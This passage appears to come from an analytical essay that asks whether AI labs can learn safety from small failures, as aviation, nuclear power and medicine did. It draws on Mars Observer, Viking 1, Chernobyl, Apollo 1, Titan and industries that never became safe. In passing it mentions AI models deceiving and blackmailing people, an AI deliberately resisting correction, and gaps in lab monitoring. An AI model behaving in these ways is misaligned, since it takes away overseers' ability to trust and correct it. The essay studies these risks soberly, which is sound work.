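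Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026; "ASI" means artificial superintelligence) explains why AI may be different. People can safely experiment only on AI that is too weak to kill them, and if they have misunderstood something important, they may not get to try again once AI is strong enough to kill them. Being able to retry greatly improves the odds of success. A team with a 20 percent chance of success at each attempt has an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, even if it learns nothing between them.

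Yudkowsky's main example is NASA's Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that stopped communicating in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators thought that fuel and oxidiser had leaked past a valve and collected in the pipes during 11 months of weightlessness, then exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes, good ground tests and an excellent understanding of the physics, but no test on Earth had reproduced 11 months in space.

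A plan for correcting mistakes later can also fail. Viking 1, which landed on Mars in 1976, could receive new software by radio. In 1982 an update meant to protect its battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and NASA never regained contact. Yudkowsky argues that a mistake can destroy the means of fixing mistakes, and an AI that resisted correction would do so deliberately.

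Several AI safety researchers had earlier objected that Yudkowsky undervalues learning from smaller failures. Comments on the essay quote Paul Christiano, who expects experiments and trial and error to teach people a lot about alignment, and Sam Marks, who thinks AI systems may start deceiving people before they are good at it. Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn from weaker AI. The Mars Observer would have failed much sooner without the lessons of earlier probes. The disagreement is about whether people will learn enough, and one commenter complains that the essay offers no way to measure how much carries over. Another points out that having one try doesn't make failure likely. Yudkowsky uses the fall of France in 1940 to show that a country may get only one chance in a war, but Germany also had one chance, and its plan worked.

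People disagree about whether lessons from weak AI apply to strong AI because they disagree about how similar the two are. In the discussion under *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, one participant accepts that the two situations differ but says they may be alike in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Another insists that gradual progress from weak to strong AI doesn't remove the need to generalise from one to the other. Generalising from tests failed with the Comet, because the section that passed De Havilland's tests was more resistant to fatigue than the aircraft that carried passengers.

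No airliner, reactor or pill could have killed everyone, so we can't conclude from the history of the three industries that humanity would survive the first serious failure of a superintelligence. Nobody has shown that such a failure would be final, but anyone who uses that history to predict that AI will become safe is assuming that its worst early accidents will be survivable too.

They also assume that people will respond. *Will there be warning shots?*, by Soares and Yudkowsky (August 2025), says that the public had mostly shrugged at early signs of deception and blackmail by AI models. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* considers disasters such as an AI-assisted pandemic or an attack on critical infrastructure, and finds it quite plausible that none will produce an adequate response. To be useful, a disaster must, among other conditions, happen early enough for people to act on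 it. The summer of 2026 was a partial exception to this pessimism. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped some training, Anthropic searched its own records, and fifteen states demanded evidence, though most of these responses were temporary or voluntary.

### The comparison with Chernobyl

Yudkowsky says the Soviet engineers who ran the Chernobyl reactor knew far more about their technology and took their jobs much more seriously than AI companies do now. They had a written theory, based on physics, of why the reactor should not explode. Operators had handbooks of procedures and watched their instruments day and night. The reactor exploded anyway. The labs have no comparable theory of why a superintelligence would be safe. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic more or less conceded this when he said the company had no plan yet.

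The comparison makes Chernobyl look somewhat better than it was. According to a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, at least two people had described in secret reports how this type of reactor could explode under the conditions that later destroyed it. The manuals forbade those conditions. A figure roughly equal to the number of control rods still in the core would have warned the operators that they were getting close, but the control panel didn't display it, and a computer in another building had to calculate it. The operators also ran their test at much lower power than planned. So good handbooks and constant attention did not make up for a missing instrument and a departure from the plan. OpenAI had a similar gap in 2026, when its monitoring did not cover every training run in which models could use tools.

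But the labs have had more small failures to learn from than the Soviet reactor programme shared, which is an advantage if small failures are what make an industry safe. When some fuel melted at Leningrad in 1975, the Soviet authorities withheld most of what they learned from the staff at Chernobyl. AI has had many small failures, and the public knows about a lot of them. Labs have also learned from one another's failures. For example, OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its own test runs.

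To learn enough from their failures, the labs need to find the causes. Soares and Yudkowsky contrast the labs with NASA after the 1967 fire that killed the three crew members of Apollo 1. Investigators traced the probable cause to a worn wire near a leaking coolant pipe, in a cabin full of pure oxygen, and 15 of the next 16 missions worked. Soares and Yudkowsky say that when an AI model misbehaves, its makers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out why it happened.

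*Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* makes a related point about the *Titan*, a submersible that took tourists to the wreck of the *Titanic*. Its owner, OceanGate, had fitted sensors to warn of damage to the carbon-fibre hull. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull, but nobody at the company recognised this as an emergency. The *Titan* made a few more deep dives safely, then imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

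Medicine complicates their argument, because doctors have used many drugs safely without knowing exactly how they work. A trial can show that a drug helps more people than it harms even if nobody can explain why. But trials work because the patients in a good trial resemble those who take the drug later. Retraining a model and testing it again gives similar reassurance about that model, but less about a much more capable successor.

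### Industries that didn't become safe

Aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals are themselves a selected sample. People study how they became safe because they survived long enough to do so. Barnett and colleagues' examples of cars, planes and electricity have the same bias. Three other technologies had very different endings:

- *Passenger airships* had spectacular accidents and disappeared. Britain gave up on them after the R101 crashed in 1930 and killed 48 people. The German *Graf Zeppelin* flew more than a million miles without killing a passenger, but the *Hindenburg* caught fire in 1937, killing 36 people, and the business never recovered.
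- *Leaded petrol* went on sale in 1923. Workers who made the additive died the next year, but the product stayed in use for decades while its fumes harmed people, especially children. Thomas Midgley, who developed it, insisted it was safe and gave himself lead poisoning. The last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021.
- *Asbestos* scarred the lungs of factory workers, as a British government study showed in 1930. It also causes cancers that can take decades to appear. Britain did not ban it completely until 1999.

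Airships show that an early list of disasters can be a good guide to an industry's future. A critic who said in 1930 that they would never be safe enough to compete would have been right, though the same critic might have been wrong about aeroplanes. Leaded petrol and asbestos suggest that a short list can be misleading. They harmed far more people than airships did but caused few sudden, visible disasters, so a count of accidents would have made them look much safer. If AI does its worst damage slowly, by weakening people's judgement or their control over institutions, a list of dramatic episodes could also leave it out.

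All three of the original industries became safer and none of the other three did, so adding them reduces the success rate from 100 percent to 50 percent. Neither figure is a real base rate, because the first three were selected for good outcomes and the other three for bad ones. Soares and Yudkowsky also choose their examples from failures. NASA's Viking 1 worked on Mars for six years before the update that ended its mission, and many other probes succeeded despite having only one try. Nobody has a random sample of dangerous technologies, and it is unclear what such a list would include.

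Nuclear power is only a partial success. Just Security cites a statistical analysis that associates Three Mile Island with a 72 percent fall in reactor construction worldwide. After Chernobyl, countries were more than 90 percent less likely to build nuclear plants. High costs and slower growth in electricity demand also discouraged construction, so the accidents don't explain the whole decline. But an industry can become safer and still lose the public's trust. Tangermann's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event* reports that some AI executives fear the same for their own companies. That fear gives them a commercial reason to prevent accidents, but also a reason to keep quiet about them.

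### Old lists and new ones

People have also had less time to complete the AI labs' record than those of the other three industries. The Soviet government admitted the Kyshtym explosion 32 years after it happened, and Britain released its full report on the Windscale fire after 31 years. An FDA inspector found Upjohn's unfavourable studies of Panalba about nine years after the company had received them. Most of the cases on OpenAI's page were only a few months old when the company published them. Some labs may not yet have looked for their own cases, so the AI list for 2026 will probably be longer by 2046.

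Some older failures have also been lost from the record. Few people wrote down the near misses of airmail pilots, and many who could have described them died long ago. Today's software keeps logs, users post screenshots, and reporters cover the labs far more closely than they covered most drug companies in the 1930s. The list of AI failures may therefore already be more complete for small failures than the older lists will ever be, but it is probably less complete for serious ones that companies or governments had a reason to hide.

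It would be fairer to compare today's list of AI failures with what people knew about the older industries when they were as old as AI is now. For nuclear power, that would mean leaving out Kyshtym, because the public didn't yet know about the accident.
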